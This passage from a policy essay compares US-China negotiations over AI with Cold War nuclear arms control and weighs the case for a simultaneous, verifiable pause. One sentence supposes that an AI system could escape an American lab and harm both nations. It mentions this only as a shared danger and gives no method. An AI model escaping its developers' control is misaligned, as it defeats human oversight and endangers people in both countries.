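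Some people in Beijing draw a different lesson from Cold War arms control. Mark Beall, who argues in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that Trump is in a strong position to negotiate, reminded a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade building towards nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who sees arms control as a step towards the weaker side's collapse will be suspicious of an offer from a country that is ahead.

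### Where the comparison breaks down

No country has a monopoly on advanced AI. Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, though they have far less compute. This is closer to the situation in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and the United States had many more, than to 1946, when Baruch negotiated for the only country that had them. An American lead of several years, with China unable to build anything comparable, would be closer to Baruch's position.

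AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much it endangers its owner. American bombs threatened the Soviet Union far more than they threatened the United States. An AI system that escapes from an American lab could harm both the United States and its rival, so each has a reason to want the other to be careful. Wagman's pact relies on both governments believing in this shared danger, which was much weaker in 1946.

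A lead in AI is also much easier to lose. The bombs that the United States had in 1946 would still have worked years later if it had stopped making new ones. An American lab that stops improving its models could lose a three-month lead before a long negotiation ended, so pausing alone during the talks is unattractive.

The order of concessions may be easier to settle for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Baruch and Gromyko disagreed about whether inspections should start before or after the United States gave up its bombs, because only the United States had any. The United States and China both have large AI programmes now, so they could begin a pause on the same day, provided each could check that the other had stopped.
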